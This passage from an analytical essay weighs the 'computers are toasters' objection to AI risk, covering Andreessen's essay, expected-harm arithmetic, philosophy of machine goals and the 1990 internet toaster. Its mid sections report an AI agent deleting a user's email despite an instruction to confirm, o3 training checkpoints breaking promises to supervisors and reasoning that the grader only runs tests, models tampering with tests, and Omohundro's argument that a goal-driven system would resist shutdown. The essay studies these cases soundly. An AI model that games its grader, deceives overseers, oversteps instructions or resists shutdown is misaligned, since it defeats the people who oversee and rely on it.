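# The "computers are toasters with keyboards" objection: do ordinary computing devices make AI risk a lesser concern?

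## The argument and the terms it depends on

"Computers are toasters with keyboards" is a slogan for an objection to worrying about artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents argue that computers are ordinary machines. Most are built into washing machines, cars and thermostats, and nobody worries about thermostats. Since AI is software that runs on computers, they conclude that fear of it must be overblown. The usual reply is that a system's danger depends on what it can do and affect, and hardly at all on what it looks like.

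The exact wording has no known author, but the comparison is fairly common, mostly as a joke. In *Is Humankind Toast?*, a blog post of April 2025, the fantasy novelist James Enge joked that he was worried about consciousness in large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) "and also my toaster", which can brown four slices at once, more than any human could. He then argued seriously that current methods will not produce an artificial consciousness and called the doom talk "hype by hucksters". The satirical website ClickHole parodied warnings about runaway machines with a piece in which scientists warn that by 2045 the toaster will be able to shoot toast at people. The investor Marc Andreessen made the comparison seriously in a widely read 2023 essay.

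Underneath the jokes there is an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Computers are ordinary machines, and most of them are parts of appliances.
2. Nobody has good reason to fear an appliance.
3. What holds for appliances holds for computing as a whole, AI included.
4. So nobody has good reason to fear AI.

Premises 1 and 2 are roughly true. Toasters do start fires, but nobody considers that a global problem. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which people support in three different ways. The argument from numbers is that most computers are mundane, so computing as a whole carries little risk. The argument from kind is that a computer is a machine like a toaster, without life or wants, so it cannot turn against anyone. The argument from experience is that people have lived with billions of computers without catastrophe, so they should not expect one.

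These arguments need separate tests, though people can easily switch between them mid-conversation. For example, a single machine that could wreck an economy would refute the argument from numbers, but not the argument from kind if the machine did so only because a person ordered it to.

### Form, capability and reach

Part of the trouble is that the word "computer" covers form, capability and reach without distinguishing them. Form is what a device looks like, what shops sell it as and what people ordinarily do with it. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can carry out. Reach is the people, machines and networks a system can affect. The slogan encourages listeners to infer capability and reach from form.

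An incident from early 2026 shows how that inference can fail. Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, had told the AI assistant OpenClaw to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) recounted that it began mass-deleting her email, and that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, a small desktop computer. The outcome depended on the software's access to her mail and its ability to carry out a long series of steps unprompted, not on the form of the machine. OpenClaw is an example of an agent, an AI model set up to take actions through software or devices, whereas a plain chatbot only answers.

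*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, divides a concept close to reach into three parts. Criticality is the importance of whatever the system interacts with, so a power grid ranks above a shopping list. Access is the set of channels open to the system, such as an internet connection or other programs it can call on. Permissions are what it is authorised to do, such as spend money or execute code. A customer service chatbot and an agent with a cloud computing account could contain the same model and differ on all three.

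Most computers are embedded systems, which control the products they are part of, such as the one that runs a washing machine's cycle. The chip inside is usually a microcontroller, which is small and cheap and has its processor, memory and connections on one piece of silicon. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday objects that contain a computer and have a network connection. Ubiquitous computing is the spread of computers into ordinary objects until people stop noticing them. A botnet is a large group of connected devices that an attacker has hijacked and controls together.

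A general-purpose computer, such as a laptop or a data-centre server, can run any program within the limits of its memory and speed. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer trains it, and usually runs it, in data centres. Engineers measure the training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions. *California SB 53* (2025), a statute archived by AGORA, counts a model as frontier only if its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, including operations on whole numbers.

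"Catastrophic" also needs a definition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential" for human extinction. For lesser catastrophes, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave a rough scale in 2008. It counted an event that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake. The institute deliberately set no exact threshold between those figures.

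California's legislators set a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The two dollar thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, so two people can both say "catastrophic risk from AI" and mean very different things. The toaster comparison mostly concerns the larger kind of catastrophe.

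Someone can also accept that AI poses a catastrophic risk without believing that it threatens extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then explained, in Schneier on Security's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), that he does not think AI threatens extinction at all. He does rank its risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and thinks people should take it seriously without panicking.

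### Counting harmless machines

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a whole collection of systems, the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them for each system and add up the results:

$$E = \sum_i p_i\, d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that system $i$ causes a disaster in a given year, $d_i$ is the damage if it does, and $E$ is the expected harm per year. The formula does not include the proportion of harmless systems. Adding a harmless system barely changes the total, because it does not reduce the expected harm from the others.

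Suppose the world has 20 billion connected devices, which is the right order of magnitude, and each causes $1 of expected harm a year through fires, break-ins and the like. Suppose it also has ten very powerful systems, each with a 1% chance per year of causing $10 trillion in damage.

| | Number of systems | Expected harm each, per year | Expected harm in total | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
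| Ordinary devices | 20 billion | $1 | $20 billion | about 2% |
| Powerful systems | 10 | $100 billion | $1 trillion | about 98% |

Ordinary devices make up nearly all the systems here but account for only about 2% of the expected harm. The argument from numbers is correct that a computer picked at random is almost certain to be harmless, but this gives no information about the total harm. The typical system accounts for $1 of expected harm, while the mean is about $51 because ten of the 20 billion systems raise the average. Adding another 20 billion toasters would halve the proportion of dangerous systems and raise the expected harm by $20 billion.

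The table also slightly favours the sceptic because it treats the two rows as separate. If a powerful system (or a person with a botnet) can take over a few million connected heaters and cameras, the spread of the IoT raises the damage figure in the second row. People can cite the IoT on either side because more connected devices make the average computer more mundane but may also make the worst case worse. Whether they do depends on how well manufacturers secure them, which a count of devices doesn't measure.

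The arithmetic doesn't show that 1% is right. That figure is arbitrary and very high: ten independent systems at 1% each would mean nearly a 10% chance of a ten-trillion-dollar disaster every year, and better than even odds of one within seven years. At 0.02%, or one in 5,000, the two rows are equal. At one in a million, the ten systems together contribute $100 million of expected harm, and the ordinary devices account for more than 99% of the total. A sceptic can therefore accept the whole calculation and still be right about AI if the probability is tiny, so the dispute is about that probability.

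There is little evidence on how likely AI is to escape human control. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems posed no immediate risk of doing so, and described the likelihood, nature and timing of the future risk as uncertain. Models have become considerably more capable since then, but the likelihood is no easier to estimate. Thoughtful sceptics argue about the risk directly, without relying on a comparison between computers and toasters. Mitchell (2019) argued in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* that talk of superhuman AI rests on flawed intuitions about intelligence. Others expect AI to be adopted slowly enough for society to adjust.

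An expected-harm calculation can compare risks only if its damages are finite and somebody has given a reason for its probabilities. Assuming infinite damages therefore doesn't make up for the missing number. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, suggested that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", counts against the sceptics. But any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a toaster with one chance in a trillion trillion of ending the world would be infinitely dangerous too.

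### Calculators did not take over the world

In its well-known short form, the argument from experience is that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and didn't take over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading voice among those worried about AI, includes it in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, in a list of remarks he says he had read in articles or heard at conferences. The same list includes the argument that machines have never killed millions of humans, so, by induction, they never will. Russell does not name the speakers, so the wording comes from an opponent of these arguments. He thinks such arguments "hardly merit refutation", and the article does not try to refute the one about calculators.

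That is too quick, because the remark is right that being better than people at a task does not by itself make a machine dangerous. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a sceptical web page from AI Myths, makes this point with a calculator. If "superintelligent" only means exceeding human intelligence at something, then a basic calculator is already superintelligent, and the word no longer implies danger. People who worry about AI therefore need a stronger definition, and the usual one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A calculator does not meet it, because it works in only one domain.

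Calculators have been safe because they have narrow capability and almost no reach. They only do arithmetic, and a person has to read the display and act on the result. A past record is evidence about a new system to the extent that the new system shares whatever kept the old ones safe. The next calculator will be safe for the same reasons, even if it runs a million times faster. Those reasons don't apply to a system that writes and runs its own programs and holds the password to a bank account.

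Many cases fall in between. Decades of experience with washing machines provide good evidence about the risk of floods and fires in a Wi-Fi-connected model, but almost none about the risk of hijacking, because earlier machines had no network connection.

The length of the record matters too. A rough statistical rule is that after $n$ independent trials without a single event, we can rule out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above about $3/n$. Using the invented figures again, if 20 billion devices run for a year without a catastrophe, the yearly rate per device is probably below about one in seven billion. (This overstates the evidence, since one flaw can sit in millions of devices at once and they are not really independent.) Ten powerful systems that run for three years without a catastrophe make 30 system-years, which rules out only yearly rates above about $3/30$, or 10%. Even if each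 system had the full 1% yearly risk, the chance of no catastrophe over those three years would be about 74%. Ruling out a 1% risk would take about 300 system-years without a catastrophe.

So a short clean record with new systems is only weak evidence that they are safe, and the huge clean record with devices can strengthen it only if the two belong in the same population, which is the point in dispute. The record is no help in estimating the risk of extinction, because anyone alive to consult it will find no extinctions, however large the danger was.

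Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* makes a more careful version of the argument from experience. It invites readers who fear mass unemployment "or worse" from AI to consider why digital computers didn't make mathematicians obsolete. "Computer" was once a job title for people who worked out navigational tables and ledgers by hand. Machines took over the calculating, and mathematicians kept the work of proving things. This history is decent evidence about machines that calculate, but weaker evidence about AI systems, which now write proofs too. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, and AI has since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Mathematicians may well keep their jobs, but that prediction needs support from something other than the history of calculating machines.

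The opposite mistake is to disregard the past altogether. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer successor to the 2021 survey, describes any use of the past to predict a safe future for AI as standing "on shaky ground". Yet it also calls the progress of AI exponential, a claim that can only be based on the past. Both sides extrapolate, so the useful question is which features of the old cases also apply to AI.

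### The objection among its relatives

Yampolskiy sorted objections to AI risk into six groups, covering priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous objections. Most of the objections that the toaster comparison suggests are in the technical group. The entry "AI Can be Just a Tool" covers the idea that AI can stay an assistant in particular domains, like satellite navigation, and never become an independent agent. Another entry is titled "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us", and others cover consciousness and the off switch. The argument from experience appears in a list of objections he left for later work, as the claim that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity. The argument from numbers has no entry of its own, perhaps because nobody has defended it at length.

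His replies are a sentence or two each. On tools, he answers that the line between a tool and an independent system is fuzzy and will shift as the tool gains capabilities. Yue's inbox is a fair illustration, since anyone would call an email assistant a tool until it ignored an instruction to wait. On bodies, he points out that an internet connection gives a system access to hired help, digital currency, the IoT, computer-run infrastructure, and even laboratories that make DNA to order. He is right that lacking a body is no great handicap to a system that can pay people to do physical work. But this list only shows that harm is possible. It doesn't show how likely a system is to use these channels or how far the people involved would go along, and the missing probability depends on both.

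Yampolskiy opposes the sceptics he catalogues. He borrows his terms from the literature on climate change denial, attributes much scepticism to ignorance, bias or financial interest, and closes with countermeasures against it. The 2023 survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy goes further and sorts the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves little room for one that turns out to be correct. Both are useful as an index of what sceptics have said, but their verdicts on the objections should be given less weight. Yampolskiy does, though, concede that the evidence for danger is weaker for future superintelligent systems than for existing ones, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

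Swoboda and colleagues give the sceptics a fairer hearing in a paper published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. They took three sceptical arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews, wrote each out in numbered premises without attributing it to any one person, and checked it step by step. They too reject the arguments, and one co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But readers can see which premise they reject and can dispute their reasons for rejecting it.

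One of the three, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, has little to do with the toaster comparison, but it is a common complaint. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of Russell's book in Physics Today, objects that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about algorithmic injustice. The other two are closely related to the argument from kind.

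The Argument from Human Frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, starts from the premise that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, bias or malice. Reducing those failings would then reduce the risk, and there are good reasons to reduce them anyway, so scenarios about runaway superintelligence would deserve few extra resources. Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks do shrink this way. They object that a defender can save the first premise from counterexamples only by tracing every harm back to some human lapse, which makes the premise true of all technology and therefore uninformative. The toaster comparison has the same problem. "A machine is only as dangerous as the people who use it" is equally true of a bread knife and a missile, so it doesn't help anyone decide which needs stricter controls.

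The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is a scholarly version of the claim that people could just pull the plug. Before a superintelligent system could destroy anyone, people would have to build it, give it the resources it runs on, automate the economy, let it near weapons and then fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each step. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that intervention would work once such a system exists, because it could persuade people, hack systems or copy itself to get around them. They consider not building it more promising, provided that people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to avoid building it. On cooperation, they point out that no leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

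Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on how Bostrom defines the system. If it is better than people at practically everything, including persuasion and hacking, then it gets past human barriers almost by definition. That doesn't refute a sceptic who expects real systems to remain excellent at some things and poor at others. Bengio and colleagues did find this unevenness in the systems of early 2026, which were strong on expert-level questions in mathematics and science but unreliable at counting the objects in a picture. The two sides disagree about whether a sufficiently capable system can gain access that nobody granted it. Unlike a toaster, an agent that writes fluent email can at least try to talk someone into giving it a bank account, but finding out how often it would succeed requires observing such systems at work.

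## Marc Andreessen's toaster: whether a machine that is not alive can be dangerous

The argument from kind is best known from Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. AI is core to many of the startups he invests in (Fortune, 2023), so he profits if readers agree with him. His financial interest is a reason to check his reasoning, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

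Most of the essay is about jobs, inequality, censorship and the good that AI could do. The case against extinction takes only a few paragraphs, and with the gaps filled in it goes like this:

1. AI is mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own, use and control.
2. Wants and goals belong to living things, which evolution has primed over billions of years to fight for survival.
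3. AI is not alive and did not evolve, so it has no wants or goals.
4. A thing without wants or goals has no motive to kill anyone, so AI will never decide to.

Andreessen concludes that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He calls the opposite view a category error, which means describing one kind of thing in terms that only fit another, like asking what Tuesday weighs. He never quite states the second step, that only evolution could produce wants, but leaves readers to infer it from his contrast between AI and animals.

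Andreessen also complains that the fear of AI is unscientific, and asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. He then turns to the motives of the people who are worried, sorting them into sincere zealots and paid opportunists and comparing them to an apocalypse cult. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another investment firm, objects that he addresses the issue itself only in his one sentence about wants and life. That is slightly unfair, since his question about testability is a good one.

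With the toaster comparison, Andreessen argues only that AI won't decide to kill us. Of the five risks he discusses, he accepts the fifth, that bad people will do bad things with AI. He also thinks the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI. By his own account, then, AI is much more consequential than a toaster.

### Harm without a motive

Wladawsky-Berger (2023), summarising Andreessen's essay on his own blog, wrote that AI is no more likely to decide to kill you than your car is to decide to crash at high speed, or your toaster to decide to burn down the house with your family inside. The car example rather undermines the comparison, because cars decide nothing and road crashes still kill more than a million people a year. Dawson, in *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*, argued more generally that a system without volition can still act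 against human interests, and that whether AI is alive has no direct bearing on whether it could kill us.

Viruses are a better example than cars. Biologists disagree about whether a virus is alive, but nobody thinks it wants anything, and smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. This shows that something can kill on an enormous scale without wanting anything, though it doesn't refute the claim that wants come from evolution, since evolution shaped viruses.

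Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast on AI, went after the word "controlled" in a reply titled *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He called it "obviously false" that people completely control whatever they build, and added that a hacker like Andreessen should know better, a line that *Marc Andreessen’s “Why AI Will Save the World”*, another critical response, picked out for its readers. Patel pointed out that the engineers who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown. (He also cited the virology laboratory in Wuhan, which only works as an example if covid-19 leaked from it, and that is disputed.)

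An even closer example is a small program that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. It was supposed to spread quietly across the early internet. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and the copies piled up until several thousand computers were nearly useless. Morris lost control of the program within hours, even though he had written it himself.

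So harm needs no motive, and step 4 cannot support the conclusion that AI is safe. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with no aims, killed patients with overdoses. But supporters of this reply tend to overlook that its examples only involve things that don't adapt to precautions. People can study where accidents such as house fires happen and design against them, but a burglar who finds the door locked tries the window. Much of the fear about advanced AI is of a system that, like the burglar, keeps adjusting to whatever people do to stop it. Andreessen could accept every example above and still say that only living things behave that way.

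### Thermostats, chess programs and the word "want"

A toaster is an unusually easy case for Andreessen because the ordinary kind heats its element until a timer runs out, without measuring how brown the bread is. A thermostat measures the temperature and keeps the heating on until the room is warm enough, so if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. In a very thin sense, it pursues an outcome and compensates for interference.

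In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued that even a machine as simple as a thermostat can be said to believe that the room is too hot, too cold or fine. He thought that describing a machine this way can convey real information about it, and that such descriptions become more useful as machines become harder to understand. He didn't think anyone needed them for thermostats, since we understand thermostats completely without them.

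The philosopher John Searle thought this absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is no longer about the mind. He held that brains produce minds through their biology, and that running a program is not enough to produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. In 2014 he used this theory of mind to make the same argument as Andreessen, in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books. He argued that computers have no psychology at all. Engineers design them to behave as if they had motives, but they have none, so the prospect of computers that are motivated to kill us is not a real danger.

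Even if Searle is right about minds, his argument doesn't rule out harm from a machine that only acts "as if" it had motives. If a system behaves in every respect as if it were motivated to empty a bank account, the account holder loses the money whether or not the system has a psychology.

Daniel Dennett built a theory on that sort of observation. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. One can work out the physics of its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. One can study the program and assume that it runs as designed, which is slow and, for a good program, nearly hopeless too. Or one can assume that the computer is trying to win, knows the rules and the position, and will pick a strong move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. It is the only practical one for a human opponent, and he held that its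 success at prediction justifies using it. He later argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers reject that later claim, but one can use the stance to predict whether a system is dangerous without accepting it.

Andreessen's argument works only if "want" means one thing in step 3 and another in step 4. If wanting is a felt desire, he may well be right that AI wants nothing, but then step 4 fails, because a chess program feels no desire to win and still beats nearly everyone. If wanting means steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, step 3 fails, because a chess program does that without being alive.

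Alan Jacobs, a scholar of literature who annotated the essay page by page, noticed the same shift in its vocabulary. Early on, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". A few pages later, he treats AI as only code and anyone who attributes motives to it as superstitious. Jacobs sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, so he objects to the reasoning, not the conclusion. Andreessen could fairly answer that "patient" just means the tutor never snaps at a slow pupil, but then his opponents can call a system "ruthless" in the same behavioral sense.

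The point about evolution is partly right. Animals compete for territory and fight for their lives because ancestors that didn't left fewer descendants. Nobody trains AI models by letting them breed and die, so there is little reason to expect them to develop resentment or a lust for power by the same route. Much of the popular fear that they will does come from films. Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives the standard reply. He argued that a robot built only to win at chess would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. On this view, staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so a machine doesn't need to evolve a separate drive to survive.

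Omohundro's robot has to know that it has an off switch and plan around it, which real chess programs can't do. He argues that a system has a reason to protect itself if it plans well enough and its goal is open-ended enough to make the trouble worthwhile. People have to examine trained systems to find out whether any meet these conditions.

### Designed parts and trained behaviour

An engineer chose every part of a toaster for a purpose, so if it burns the toast, a repairer can open it up and find the faulty timer. In August 2025 Andreessen was still explaining why AI is "best understood as code", as his firm put it when introducing *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). That accurately describes the program that carries out the training, but the trained model is mostly a huge collection of numbers that the training procedure has adjusted little by little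 until the outputs score well. No engineer picks those numbers individually, and reading the code that runs the model reveals very little about how it will behave.

*Why AI may not save the world*, a reply by a private-equity investor who says he is no AI expert, argues that nobody knows what truly happens inside AI models, so nobody can say that they cannot develop goals. That argument is sound, but the same ignorance also counts against his own confident claim that it is "very likely" AI can develop goals nobody programmed, which he supports mainly with a list of famous people who think so.

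The effect of training on behaviour is easier to observe. Training rewards results, and different habits can produce the same results while conditions stay the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two well-known examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. In the other, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Both programs performed well in training. Toaster designers make mistakes too, but they don't normally find that a toaster that seemed to work was responding to the wrong thing.

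Neither of those programs had much of a goal. Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published that paper in July 2026, and the rest of it is about something closer to a goal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers now train most leading models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A model could learn from this to do what its developers intended, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

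The researchers' solution was to make the model believe that the grader and the developers disagreed. They wrote descriptions of imaginary worlds in which, for example, OpenAI's grader favours single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership insists on double ones. A language model expanded each description into thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI acting on it, because the model might have imitated the example. Then both copies did the same programming tasks.

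They used trivial matters of style on purpose, since neither choice is correct and nothing but the parties' preferences should tip the balance. To measure how far the model sides with the grader, they compared how often a feature, such as single quotation marks, appears in the code of the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of solutions with the feature when, according to the documents, the grader wants it and the rival party wants the opposite, and $r_2$ is the share when those preferences are swapped. Each term is the log odds, which makes shifts comparable whether the feature was initially rare or common. A positive gap means that the model's solutions favour the grader's preference over the rival party's.

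The researchers first tested the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the right party. It did worst on the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. They may be right, but the result somewhat weakens the validation.

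They then applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training, so these were not the o3 that the public used. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did when the documents set it against users, the company's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two of the others against each other, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to anybody's preferences. The shift toward the grader was large on some sets of tasks and inconsistent on others, and the researchers don't know why.

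Quotation marks are harmless, so they also ran a version about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then gets a programming task that it can complete only with that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
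|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's by nearly 70. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before training on the documents, so it didn't learn to lie from them. The difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which almost stopped it from breaking the promise. In one transcript, which the researchers say they hand-picked, the model recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that the grader only runs tests on the code, makes the promise and breaks it. A second test, in which the model has to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, showed a similar pattern.

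### Acquired aims, without settling what the model feels

These results meet part of Andreessen's challenge about testability. The hypothesis that reinforcement learning makes models track their graders could have failed if the later checkpoints had looked like the earlier ones. The results also count against step 3 in the sense of "goal" that matters for safety. The disposition to please the grader developed during training, without anyone writing an instruction for it. Assuming that the late checkpoint seeks the grader's approval predicts its behavior in situations as different as choosing quotation marks and keeping a promise. By Dennett's standard, that is a good reason to describe it as having a goal.

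Some evidence from inside models makes it harder to argue that a machine's goal is only a convenient description in the observer's head. Højmark and colleagues cite work by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers found activity inside its Claude Fable 5 model that tracked how easy a training task was to cheat on. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training scores fell. So something like a picture of the grader was helping to cause that model's behaviour.

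The experiment still leaves a lot uncertain. It covers one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs, though that would not easily explain why the effect grew between checkpoints. Training also affects some models more than others. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained two other models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by tampering with the tests. On one measure of style, the lean towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot AI.

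The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, as the researchers acknowledge. The difference is important because the second kind of model would lose its reason to behave once nobody could grade or change it.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model is conscious. A model that felt nothing could produce every number in the table, so Searle could accept all of them and keep his view. Andreessen could too, as long as he means only that AI has no inner life. But the results make it harder for him to say that a machine without an inner life has no aims worth worrying about. The aim in this case was petty, and its worst result was a broken promise about a file-editing tool. A model with this kind of aim would need far more capability and reach to cause a catastrophe.

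### Who controls the code

That leaves the first step, that people build, own and control AI. OpenAI built and owned the o3 checkpoints. But when what the leadership wanted conflicted with what the grader would reward in the invented documents, the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader. The company could still have deleted the model at any time, so it was in control in one important sense. But it didn't have the kind of control that an owner has over a toaster, because a toaster can't do well on a test for the wrong reasons.

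Even complete control of AI wouldn't settle whether it is dangerous, because that would also depend on who had the control. Andreessen said on a podcast that AI is "hyperdemocratizing", since hundreds of millions of people already use it. Nonzero's newsletter piece *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* objects that wide use would itself give power to whoever runs the system, because so many people would come to rely on it for advice. Andreessen had himself predicted that AI would become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he used this to argue that a small group shouldn't get to decide what it may say. That prediction fits poorly with the toaster comparison in the same essay. If AI does become that control layer, it will reach almost everything, and a petty aim or an ordinary bug will matter much more than it does in a coding test.

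Andreessen hasn't disowned the 2023 argument. In January 2026 his firm reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (a16z, 2023), a conversation recorded shortly after the essay came out. But his newer interviews emphasize other arguments. In April, in *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (a16z, 2026), he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people in it. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), recorded for a Washington think tank, he blamed regulation and poor infrastructure for many of the biggest obstacles to progress. These claims are about how quickly people will adopt AI, and they don't depend on whether AI is alive.

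## The internet toaster of 1990: whether household devices are appliances or computers

Andreessen could use a toaster as his example of a lifeless machine because toasters usually have little to do with computing, but one toaster went online before most people did. Dern's *Your Internet Consultant*, an early guide to life online, reports that in October 1989 Dan Lynch, who ran the Interop trade show for network engineers, promised the programmer John Romkey a starring place at the next show if he could put his toaster on the internet. Romkey, who had helped write some of the first software that connected IBM PCs to the internet, showed a working internet toaster at Interop 1990.

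The toaster was a Sunbeam model that lowered the bread when the power came on and lifted it out when the power went off, so a computer only had to control the electricity. Romkey wired the toaster to a relay (an electrically operated switch) and the relay to a laptop's printer port. When someone sent a command over the network, the laptop closed the relay and the bread went down. Keeping the relay closed longer made the toast darker. The commands followed a protocol that engineers normally use to monitor and adjust equipment such as routers. Auerbach (2021), who wrote part of the control software, recalled in *Toasternet Part I and II*, a post to an internet history mailing list, that the settings covered darkness, the number of slices and the type of bread, including Pop-Tarts.

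A person still had to put the bread in until a small robotic crane took over at the 1991 show, according to Living Internet's *The Internet Toaster*. In *The Internet's First Smart Device*, a 2019 interview by the security company Avast, Romkey said that a union contract barred exhibitors from preparing food, so his team had to keep toasting the same two slices very lightly. Auerbach said instead that everyone forgot to bring bread, and that they re-toasted a single slice until it shattered when a visitor tried to butter it.

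This toaster was clearly not a computer, because the computer was a separate laptop sitting next to it. The laptop could run any program that fitted in its memory, while the toaster could only produce heat. The two are no longer together. Romkey (2026), in *Internet Talk Radio*, another thread on the same mailing list, wrote that the toaster still works, with "a slightly concerning aroma". The control unit hasn't survived.

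Romkey told Avast that he had wondered early on who would be able to see and control a toaster online, and what would happen if someone switched it on for ten hours while its owner was away. The network connection let the laptop, and anyone who could send it a command, control a heating element in someone's kitchen, even though the toaster itself was no hotter or smarter than before.

The toaster became an emblem of the Internet of Things largely because it was silly. MIT Technology Review's *Internet on a Chip*, written about ten years later, says that engineers joked about networked kitchens all the more because nobody could work out why anyone would want one. Programmers at Carnegie Mellon University had already wired up a Coke machine in the early 1980s so that they could check from their desks whether it had cold bottles. *History of IoT*, another thread on that list, discusses the machine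 as a rival candidate for the first such device. But people could operate the toaster from a distance, while the Coke machine only reported its contents.

### Computers that people stop noticing

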